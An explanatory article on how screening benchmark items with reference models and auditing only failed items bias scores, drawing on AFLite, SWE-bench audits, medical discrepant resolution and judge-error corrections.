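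A benchmark can hide a reference model's errors either by using the model's answers as the gold labels or by keeping only the questions it gets right. If the model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, it scores 100 out of 100 with the first method and 80 out of 80 with the second, which deletes the 20 questions it got wrong. The two methods affect other models differently. When the reference model's answers are the labels, a related model gets credit for making the same mistake, and a better model loses a point for the right answer. Deleting the question only spares the related model a penalty and denies the better model a chance to show its strength.

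Kim and colleagues demonstrated the more serious version of this bias by using one model's answers as the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

Leaving the test under study out of the diagnosis can also cause errors. The protocol for *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, a study comparing two kinds of scan, relies on a panel of specialists because no single test can serve as the gold standard. If the panel sees the scans under study, the scans may appear more accurate than they are, but without them the panel may misdiagnose patients. The panel could reach a verdict without the scans and then reconsider with them, but the METRIC researchers considered this too slow for a large study. This would be easier with benchmark items, because an expert could record a verdict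 on the gold label before seeing the reference model's answer.

### The AFLite experiment

The main experiment on how the choice of reference model affects other models tested failure filters, which keep items the reference model gets wrong. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 language models in turn to filter the same four datasets. They call the filtering model the "adversary".

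Their filter was a modified version of AFLite, an algorithm designed to remove questions that a model can answer from superficial clues. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues analysed AFLite in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020). It first uses a briefly trained adversary to turn each question into a list of numbers. Then, over many random splits of the questions, it trains a simple classifier on one part and has it predict the answers to the rest. Questions that the classifiers usually get right count as easy. AFLite removes the easiest ones and repeats until few easy questions remain or the dataset reaches a minimum size. Filtering SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, cut a model's accuracy from 92% to 62%.

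Phang and colleagues wanted to filter only the test questions, so they trained the classifiers on training questions alone. In each round, all the classifiers predicted the answer to every remaining test question, and the filter removed every question whose share of correct predictions reached a threshold. The original algorithm limits how many questions can be removed in each round, but the modified one had no limit for test questions. For most adversaries, the first round removed more than half of the test questions.

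Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense. Phang and colleagues also trained each of the 18 models in full, separately from the versions used for filtering, and tested it on the filtered sets from every adversary. They averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

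Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MNLI questions, but after filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%. Random guessing would score about 33%. Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fell less, and most models stayed well above chance.

The model rankings also changed with the adversary, even when Phang and colleagues excluded cases where a model had filtered its own test. Part of this variation is probably noise, because scores on MNLI and SNLI with strong adversaries were mostly between 35% and 45%, where a few questions can move a model several places. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied.

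Almost all models fell in the ranking on tests filtered with their own base model, typically by several places, and none rose. Noise does not explain this pattern. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. The results for models in the middle are the most informative, because a model already in first place could not have risen.

Phang and colleagues found signs of the same penalty in ANLI, a dataset of questions people wrote to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large was the target in the second and third rounds. Most models scored near chance on those questions, but RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance.

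None of these experiments tested a success filter, so any conclusion about success filters is an inference. The reverse of AFLite would keep the questions that AFLite removes. If two models have the same accuracy on the whole test, the one that does worse on the questions AFLite keeps must do better on the ones it removes. For example, if AFLite keeps a quarter of the questions and a model related to the adversary trails an equally accurate model by 9 points on them, it leads by 3 points on the other three quarters. It is less certain that this carries over to current benchmarks, because Phang and colleagues reported changes in rank for small models (at most 1.5 billion parameters), and today's success filters rely on a model's answers or on full agent runs instead of simple classifiers.

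### What else a failure filter collects

The filtered MNLI and SNLI sets also contained too many questions on which people disagreed. Five people had labelled each question, and at least three had to agree on the answer. Average agreement on the questions that survived was lower when the adversary was stronger, whereas people agreed strongly on the questions removed in the first round. Low agreement can mean that a question is difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and Phang and colleagues could not tell which applied.

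Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, excludes candidate questions that leading models could answer when tested. A test built this way can contain many flaws. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check every question with help from models. They confirmed 668 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain.

One faulty question concerned speculative decoding, a method in which a small "draft" model proposes text and a larger model accepts or rejects it. The question asked what fraction of proposals would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. In theory the fraction is exactly 1, but HLE's answer was "less than 1" because of small rounding differences in hardware. A model that gave the right answer would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass the filter.

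The corrections raised scores by about 7 to 10 points overall and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose text or answer had been wrong. On those questions, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. The seven models in the main comparison kept the same order, except that two models that had tied at 30.0% separated slightly.

These results do not show how many of the flaws came from the failure filter. Zhai and colleagues had no unfiltered questions for comparison, and expert questions are hard to write, so some may contain errors even without the filter. Some of the 1,143 corrections changed only the explanation, which does not affect scores. The gains may also be slightly too large, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when they looked for errors, and models proposed some of the corrections. Incorporation bias is therefore possible even though experts made the final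 decisions.

### Checks with a second model family

Some developers ask a model from another family to check their screening. Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) did so for *Ambig-DS*, a benchmark that tests whether agents notice when a data-science task is ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote clear tasks to make them ambiguous and helped verify the results, and people then reviewed each one. Of the 149 tasks they screened, 112 entered the benchmark. Three models later applied the same checklist to the candidates. Claude Opus 4.7's verdicts on whether to keep a task matched the final decision 85% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5.4 and 81% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

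The similar figures suggest that the decisions did not depend heavily on Claude's judgement. They are weaker evidence that the decisions were right. If the audit covered all 149 tasks, a verifier that approved everything would have matched the final decision 75% of the time. Claude's slightly higher figure may also reflect incorporation bias, because Claude had helped with the original verification. As Stoisser and colleagues point out, the audit cannot show whether another model would have proposed the same candidates.

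In *Maya a1* (Khan and Logesh L, 2026), Qwen3.8-27B both wrote and screened the texts for several classification tasks. It wrote short texts to fit a given label, then classified each one in a separate call without seeing that label. The researchers discarded any text on which the two labels differed. They kept 95.5% of the plain sentiment texts but only 48% of those for classifying message urgency. Gemma 4 31B, a model from another family, then labelled the test items without seeing Qwen's labels and agreed with them on 94.4% to 99.1% of items, depending on the test set.

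Of 90 support tickets in JSON, a structured data format, the filter kept the 58 that Qwen labelled as intended. Gemma agreed with Qwen on 56 of these, which is good evidence that the retained labels are not peculiar to Qwen but does not show how Gemma would have labelled the 32 discarded tickets. If all 90 intended labels were correct, Gemma's accuracy on the full pool could be anywhere from 62% to 98%, compared with 64% for Qwen. Khan and Logesh L acknowledge that their filter removes hard but valid cases and leaves in any mistake that Qwen makes consistently.

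Agreement also does not prove that the retained labels are correct. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI in dentistry, distinguishes the independence of a gold standard from its accuracy. A dentist who reads a three-dimensional scan without seeing the ordinary X-ray provides an independent check on the X-ray, but the scan still misses about a tenth of cases. Gemma's check is also less independent than the dentist's, because models from different families share some errors. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

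### Panels of several families

A panel of reference models from different families can reduce the advantage of any one family. In the ten-task example, suppose the developers keep a task if either A1 or B1 gets it right. Tasks 1 to 9 stay, and A2 and B2 tie again with six out of nine each. But both now score 67% instead of 60%, because the credit-note task is still excluded.

Panels can help with failure filters too. Phang and colleagues suggest that using several adversaries might spread the penalty more fairly, though it would cost more and would still select too many questions on which people disagree. Panel members also remain at a disadvantage, because each correct answer makes the filter more likely to remove an item that the member can solve. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* gives a formula for the direction of this effect.

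How much a panel helps depends on how often its members fail together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information, where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation:

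effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For the nine models, this gives 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6.

Kohli was studying panels that grade answers, but the same counts show what different success filters would have kept.

| Retention rule | Pairs kept out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The best single model is right | 718 |
| A majority of the nine is right | 720 |
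| All nine are right | 290 |
| At least one of the nine is right | 949 |

A majority vote keeps barely more valid pairs than the best single model, and requiring all nine models to be right is far stricter. Keeping a pair when any model succeeds retains the most valid pairs, but it still loses 51. If the models' errors had been independent, the expected loss would have been less than one pair. The sample deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so the loss might be smaller on clearer questions.

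The lenient rule is also poor at catching wrong labels. On 710 of the 1,000 pairs, at least one model chose a wrong label. If the gold label had contained the same mistake, that model would have counted as succeeding and the pair would have stayed. Developers who use a panel to find wrong labels therefore have to weigh catching more of them against losing valid hard items.

Models from different companies can still make correlated errors. In Gorbett and colleagues' main comparison, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, while two from different families both accepted 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, and a second way of reading the models' verdicts slightly favoured pairs from the same family. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as its origin.

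Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, chose panels by behaviour instead. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how similar each pair's answers were by compressing them together. Panels of five models with dissimilar answers gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other panels of similar ability.

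The remaining error is likely to be largest on tasks without answer options. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that no tested model solved some of the open-ended mathematics and programming problems, while at least one model solved almost every multiple-choice question. Lucky guesses probably explain some of this difference, since at least one model in a large group will usually pick the right option by chance. An agent is much less likely to finish a long task by luck, so screening with even a broad panel may reject valid agent tasks that none of its models can solve.

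## Audits that check only the items models fail

Researchers often recheck a benchmark's gold labels after its release. Checking every item takes a lot of work, so they usually start with the ones that strong models got wrong. This is better than a success filter, which would have discarded those items. But some items that models got right also have wrong labels, and an audit that skips them can raise a model's score above its true accuracy.

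### Why the score can only go up

A wrong label can distort a score by producing a false failure when the model answers correctly, or a false pass when the model makes the same mistake as the label.

In an invented benchmark of 1,000 questions, 50 have a wrong answer key. A model answers 800 questions correctly but gets credit for only 765. Auditors recheck the 235 questions it failed, correct the wrong keys they find, and rescore the model.

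| Key and answer | Questions | First score | Score after the audit | Truly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key, right answer | 760 | 760 | 760 | 760 |
| Correct key, wrong answer | 190 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong key, right answer | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong key, answer matches the key | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong key, some other wrong answer | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 765 | 805 | 800 |

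The auditors find 45 of the 50 wrong keys, and the score rises from 76.5% to 80.5%. The true score is 80%. The extra half point comes from the five false passes, which the auditors never see.

Suppose a model answers T questions correctly, but the benchmark wrongly fails F of those answers and wrongly passes P incorrect ones. The model's initial score is T − F + P. Auditors who check only the failures can change failures to passes but not the reverse, so the score cannot fall. If they find every false failure, it rises to T + P.

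In this example the audit still helped, since the score went from 3.5 points too low to 0.5 points too high. An audit like this reduces the error only when there are more than twice as many false failures as false passes. With ten of each, the errors would cancel out and the original score would be exactly right, but the audit would make it a point too high.

Deleting the 45 faulty questions instead of correcting them would also raise the score, to 765 out of 955, or 80.1%, because every deleted question was a failure. Even auditors who decided each of the 235 failures at random, by tossing a coin, would turn about 117 of them into passes and raise the score to 88%.

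### Discrepant resolution

Medical researchers call the equivalent procedure discrepant resolution, or discrepant analysis. They use it when comparing a new test with an older one that makes mistakes, because a better new test will often disagree with the older one and look worse than it is. They run a third, more trusted test, called the resolver, on the samples where the two tests disagree. If the resolver contradicts the older test, they change the older test's result. Where the first two tests agree, they assume that both are right.

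In a benchmark audit, the tested model corresponds to the new test, the answer key to the older test, and the auditor to the resolver. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* treats discrepant testing as an example of verification bias. In discrepant testing, unlike in partial verification, researchers keep the unchecked cases in the calculation and count them as correct.

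*The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* (Hadgu, 1996), published in *The Lancet*, challenged the method when many researchers were using it to estimate the accuracy of DNA-based tests for chlamydia. The title of a later paper by Hadgu calls it "a biased and an unscientific method". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made both objections in draft guidance for test manufacturers, *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2003). The method is biased because results can move from disagreement to agreement but not the other way. It is unscientific because the new test's results help determine the standard used to judge it, which is a form of incorporation bias.

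The FDA's draft illustrates this with 220 hypothetical patients. The new test and the older one agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. The resolver, which is always right in this example, agrees with the new test on eight of the other nine. Changing the older test's result for those eight patients raises the apparent agreement to 219 out of 220, or 99.5%. But the FDA also gives every patient's true diagnosis, and both tests were wrong on seven of the 211 patients they agreed on. They missed six people with the disease and gave one healthy person a positive result.

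The next table compares the new test's figures before and after discrepant resolution with the true values. The FDA tells manufacturers not to calculate sensitivity and specificity as in the first two columns.

| Measure of the new test | Against the older test | After discrepant resolution | Against the true diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
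| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |

Discrepant resolution brought the specificity closer to the truth but moved the other two figures further away. The sensitivity, already too high, ended up more than 11 points above the true value. The FDA also points out that replacing the resolver with a coin toss would improve the apparent agreement, to about 98% in this example. Its remedy is to run the resolver on every disagreement and on a random sample of the agreements. The FDA issued the final version of the guidance in 2007.

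Some researchers now retest disagreements without changing any results. Tai, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, compared a new test for 22 respiratory targets, mostly viruses, with an established one. They retested 86 disagreements with a third test, which matched the new test in 55 cases and the established one in 31. They published these counts but did not change the main results, because they had used the third test only on disagreements and it could also be wrong.

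This decision had a large effect on some of the figures. The new test detected rhinoviruses or enteroviruses in 172 (91.5%) of the 188 newly collected samples where the established test had found them. If Tai and colleagues had accepted the third test's result for each of the 21 disagreements about these viruses, the figure would have been 174 of 177 (98.3%).

In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, Farnsworth, Ren and colleagues (2026) recalculated their new test's performance after investigating its disagreements with the comparison tests. The new test initially found 222 of the 260 infections that the comparison tests had found, or 85.4%. The recalculated figure was 95.3%. Almost all of the gain came from 27 results that they changed from infected to uninfected. One of these was for a fungal infection in a patient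 who had tested positive for the fungus's antigen. Farnsworth and colleagues describe antigen testing as more sensitive than PCR, yet they counted the patient as uninfected because a PCR retest was negative. They report both figures, but they did not retest the 222 positive results on which the tests agreed.

Methodologists generally advise against discrepant resolution, according to *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a gold standard. Variants of it are still used. In *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, researchers ran a third test on the samples where the first two disagreed and took the majority of the three results as the new standard. When the first two tests agree, they already form a majority, so this procedure cannot correct a mistake they share.

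### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from open-source projects. The model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that February to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

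The auditors selected 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The auditors found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests passed only solutions written in a particular way. One task required a program to read type hints, but its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description did not mention, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. One description covered a single bug, while the tests also covered two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

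The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them. The other 362 tasks were not audited. From the audit alone, the share of faulty tasks in the full benchmark could be anywhere from 16.4% (82 of 500), if all the unaudited tasks are sound, to 88.8% (444 of 500), if all of them are faulty.

The top of the range is very unlikely, because most of the faults the engineers found cause tests to reject correct solutions. Such a fault would usually have kept o3 from solving the task consistently, so the task would probably have been among the 138. For this kind of fault, the true share is likely much closer to 16.4%.

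Tests that accept incomplete solutions make a task easier to pass, so most tasks with this fault would be among the 362 that nobody audited. The audit therefore provides very little evidence about how many of o3's passes were undeserved.

A pass also doesn't prove that a task is sound. OpenAI found that a later model, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the later history of Django, the project the task came from. If OpenAI had audited only the tasks GPT-5.2 failed, it would have missed these 31.

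### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the audit of its 731 public tasks. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

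The engineers formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. This reduces the risk of incorporation bias in their decisions, but it cannot correct for the choice of tasks.

OpenAI reports the two counts as 27.4% and 34.1% of all 731 tasks, which treats the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag as sound, although nobody reviewed them. On the engineers' count, the broken share could in principle be anywhere from 34.1% to 94.9%. "Not broken" was the engineers' most common label for none of the 286 flagged tasks, which suggests that the filter flagged only fairly clear cases. A looser filter would probably have found more broken tasks.

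Unlike the SWE-bench Verified audit, this one also looked for tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Passes on broken tasks must be fairly common, whatever the cause. The best pass rate on the public tasks was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, which leaves only 482, so at least 105 of the 587 passes were on broken tasks. Some of these passes may be legitimate, because a model can guess an unstated requirement, but an audit of that model's failures would have examined none of them.

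A random check of the 445 unflagged tasks would narrow the range considerably. Reviewing 60 of them would add about a fifth to the engineers' work. If the engineers found no broken tasks, they could be 95% confident that at most about 5% of the unflagged tasks, or 22, were broken. The broken share of the whole benchmark would then be between 34% and 37%. If they found six, they would estimate that about 44 of the unflagged tasks were broken, along with 40% of the whole benchmark, give or take several points. They would also find some undeserved passes that the filter had missed, so the check could lower models' scores as well as raise them.

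### Choosing questions from many models' answers

Like discrepant resolution, the audit of cybersecurity quizzes checked only disagreements, here between the answer key and the answers of ten models. It flagged 1,140 questions, and of those the verifier checked, the key was wrong and the models were right on 23.8%. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* states that this figure is the precision of the flag, not an error rate for the benchmarks.

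The eight benchmarks in the audit contain 48,662 questions, so the 238 confirmed errors are about 0.5% of the total. The true rate could be higher, because the audit doesn't flag questions where most models agree with a wrong answer key.

| Benchmark | Items | Items checked | Confirmed faulty | Share of checked items | Minimum share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |
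| SWE-Bench Pro (engineers' review) | 731 | 286 | 249 | 87.1% | 34.1% |
| Eight cybersecurity benchmarks | 48,662 | 998 | 238 | 23.8% | 0.5% |

The share of checked items found to be faulty cannot show which benchmark has the most faults, because it depends on how the auditors chose the items and what they counted as a fault. If they check only the items that look obviously faulty, the share will be high even for a good benchmark.

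*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses models' passes as well as their failures. Most benchmarks report one average score per model. The paper shows that if this average captures all the information about a model's ability in its answers, more capable models must be more likely to get each question right. Models that get one question right should then also tend to get any other question right. A question that breaks this pattern, for example because weak models pass it and strong ones fail, is worth checking.

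For each question, Truong and colleagues calculated how strongly success on it correlated with success on each other question, and averaged the results. Experts then read the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark with the highest share of faults, 84% of the 50 had real ones. The method needs answers from many different models, and they recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. It can also flag sound questions if a benchmark tests several unrelated skills, because a model may be good at one and bad at another.

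Because the method uses passes as well as failures, it can find some faults that an audit of failures would miss. AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, has a prompt in slang that asks for a story about a scheming "bird", meaning a woman, to test whether models will write a negative stereotype. Models that didn't know the slang wrote about actual birds and scored better than models that understood the request, so the evidence of the fault was in the passes. But the method can't detect a wrong answer key that every model matches, because there is no variation in the results to compare.

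Truong and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, to try to measure how many faulty questions their method misses. An earlier revision had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. The method ranked many of these near the top of its list but found the rest more slowly, and none of the statistics they tried found all 88. With the method's help, an expert also found 16 invalid questions that the revision had missed, and Truong and colleagues call the earlier labels "a biased subset". Any estimate of what the method misses therefore depends on what earlier auditors looked for.

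The disagreement is partly about what counts as a fault. Truong and colleagues reviewed the first 100 GSM8K questions, regardless of model results, and judged about 30 invalid. Nearly all of these had grading problems, which the earlier revision had not counted. For example, a grader might accept "$7" but not "$7.00".

### What targeted audits are good for

Targeted audits find more errors for the same amount of work, which is the main argument for them. In the 1,000-question example, checking the 235 failures finds 45 wrong keys, about one for every five questions. Checking 235 questions at random would find about 12, and checking all 765 passes would find only five. Starting with the failures is sensible if the aim is to repair the benchmark.

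Audits that check only the items models fail can find faults that a broader review missed. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. A later audit still found at least 82 faulty tasks among those 500. It had more reviewers per task, and they could concentrate on tasks that models had failed.

Such repairs can greatly change a model's ranking. Truong and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before the earlier revision and the second-highest after it. When scores are close to the maximum, most of the remaining failures may come from faulty questions, and correcting a few of them can reorder the models.

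A targeted audit gives good evidence that faults exist, and it sets a minimum for how many there are. If the engineers' judgements are right, at least 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified is faulty, whatever the state of the other 362 tasks. A targeted audit can also explain a model's failures. OpenAI wanted to know why strong models were still failing, and the engineers judged 59.4% of the tasks that o3 could not solve reliably to be faulty.

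An audit of only the failed items can show whether the models or the answer key are right more often when they disagree. The FDA allows the same conclusion about two diagnostic tests from discrepant resolution if the resolver is perfect, but warns that the results cannot show how much better one test is than the other. In the cybersecurity audit, the key was right more often than the models on the flagged questions, but this does not give the accuracy of either on the full set.

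To estimate a benchmark's overall error rate or correct a model's accuracy, auditors need to check some of the items that the model passed. They also need these checks to compare models fairly, even if they apply the corrected keys to every model. Suppose a second model in the 1,000-question example is also truly right on 800 questions, and the auditors have corrected the 45 wrong keys they found among the first model's failures. The first model matched all five wrong keys that remain, so it scores 805. If the second model answers four of those five questions correctly and gives a different wrong answer to the fifth, it gets no credit for any of them and scores 796. The first model then leads by 0.9 percentage points, although the two models are equally accurate.

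## Wrong gold labels that survive screening

Besides rejecting valid items, a success filter can keep items with wrong gold labels, because the reference model sometimes gives the same wrong answer. In medicine, a test that is supposed to settle the diagnosis but sometimes errs is called an imperfect gold standard. If researchers have measured how often a model judge errs, they can correct for its mistakes with a simple formula. Otherwise, statisticians can estimate error rates from the agreement among several judges, but these estimates can be badly wrong if the judges share mistakes.

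Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong answer key. The reference model answers 80% of the other 950 correctly, and on 15 of the 50 it gives the same wrong answer as the key. The filter keeps 760 valid questions and 15 with wrong keys, so it cuts the share of wrong keys from 5% to 1.9%. But the reference model scores 100% on the finished benchmark, while a model that answers every question correctly scores 98.1%.

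### Errors that all 14 models missed

The number of wrong labels that survive depends on how readily models accept them. Some filters ask a model to judge a label instead of answering the question, and models can be lenient judges. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged all the feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, because it was incorrect or described code that wasn't in the program.

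Most models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. All 14 models missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback (a chart caption in the paper gives about 29%).

Voting helped only a little. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four models objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The next table applies these rates to a hypothetical pool of 1,000 items, 75 of them invalid. The figures are approximate, partly because some of the models' verdicts were missing.

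| Retention rule | Valid items kept | Invalid items kept | Invalid share of kept items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typical model accepts | 888 of 925 | 56 of 75 | 6.0% |
| Fewer than 4 of 14 models object | 883 of 925 | 52 of 75 | 5.5% |
| All 14 models accept | 537 of 925 | 20 of 75 | 3.5% |

Requiring all 14 models to agree would discard more than 40% of the valid items and still keep about a quarter of the invalid ones. Feedback on code is harder to judge than an answer to a multiple-choice question, and newer models may be stricter, so other filters could do better.

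### Wrong labels in JudgeBench

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) shows how wrong labels can pass a model's check. The benchmark tests whether a model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The researchers had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the question only if it produced at least one right and one wrong answer. For the knowledge questions, they counted an answer as right if it matched the key of an older benchmark, MMLU-Pro. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, rechecked the answers, and the researchers dropped those on which it disagreed with the automatic checker.

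The recheck was meant to catch correct answers that the automatic checker had marked wrong because of their format, not to find errors in the MMLU-Pro key. The requirement for mixed answers may even have increased the share of items with such errors. If the key is wrong, a model that usually gives the true answer and occasionally gives the key's answer will have mixed results, so the item meets the requirement.

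*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* later looked for wrong labels in JudgeBench and six other benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items. Item response theory is the family of statistical models that Sun and colleagues used to estimate how hard items are. The audit's version gives each model an ability, θ, and each item a curve defined by four numbers:

chance of matching the label = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

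Here b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the chance of matching the label changes with ability. The floor, c, allows for weak models that guess, and the ceiling, d, is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the label. The audit fits each item's curve twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. It flags the item if the second curve fits better, which means stronger models are less likely to match the label.

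The audit flagged 14 of the 102 JudgeBench knowledge items it examined. It also flagged 37 of 380 factuality items in RewardBench 2, whose developers had kept an item only if two model judges independently agreed on the label.

Not every flagged item has a wrong label. GPT-5.4 weighed other models' arguments for and against each label, and judged 81% of flagged items across all the benchmarks to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 3% of unflagged ones. At that rate, about 11 of the 14 flagged JudgeBench items would have real problems, but GPT-5.4's verdicts are imperfect too. The audit also flagged six expert-validated science questions, probably because weaker models guessed while stronger ones converged on a plausible wrong option.

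Like Truong and colleagues' method, this one can't detect a wrong label that every model agrees with. The researchers removed 1,685 items before fitting the curves because every generative model gave the same answer, and any such labels would be among those items.

Some models agree with wrong labels far more often than others. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores answers for use in training, agreed with the label on 78% of the flagged items in benchmarks of this kind, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks. If it were the reference model, about twice as many wrong labels would survive screening as with similar models.

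### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen (1978) published a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies their method to models that grade other models' answers.

Let t be the true share of right answers. The judge accepts a share s of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. Its observed pass rate, q, includes both:

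q = st + f(1 − t)

Subtracting f from both sides gives q − f = t(s − f), so:

t = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the judge passes 60% of a model's answers. It passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so s is 0.9 and f is 0.3. The true rate of right answers is then (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or 50%. As a check, if 500 of 1,000 answers are right, the judge passes 450 of those and 150 of the wrong ones, which makes 600, or 60%.

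The same arithmetic applies to a filter, although this is an inference from the formula. If a reference model with these error rates keeps 600 of 1,000 candidate items, 150 of the 600 have wrong labels.

This judge overestimates a model's pass rate when the true rate is below 75% and underestimates it when the true rate is above 75%. It also shrinks the differences between models, multiplying each by s − f, here 0.6. Two models with true rates of 50% and 70% would score 60% and 72%.

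Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the raw estimates of six models' win rates were clearly biased. The correction nearly removed the bias. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

Most of that uncertainty comes from estimating s and f, which requires human labels. In the 60% example, suppose people label 100 right and 100 wrong answers to measure the judge's error rates. The corrected rate is uncertain by about 9 points either way, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. If people instead labelled 200 randomly chosen answers from the model and ignored the judge, the uncertainty would be about 7 points either way.

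In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, which gave 56 pairs of judge and tested model. Even under ideal conditions, correcting the judge's verdicts would take fewer human labels than checking the answers directly in only six of those pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts would take about four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 got about 81% of the questions right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate. The correction depends on how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones, and a judge can do this poorly even when its overall accuracy is high.

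Human labels for several models' feedback can make the correction more precise. Jain and colleagues fitted the same equation to all 14 judges at once, using human labels for feedback from five models. They then estimated how much of a sixth model's feedback was valid. Their maximum error averaged 1.2 percentage points.

### When the human labels are wrong too

Choi and colleagues extend the correction to cover human checkers, who also make mistakes. If checkers accept 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and half the answers are right, they will accept 52.5% of all answers. The formula recovers the true figure of 50%, because (0.525 − 0.1) / (0.95 − 0.1) = 0.5.

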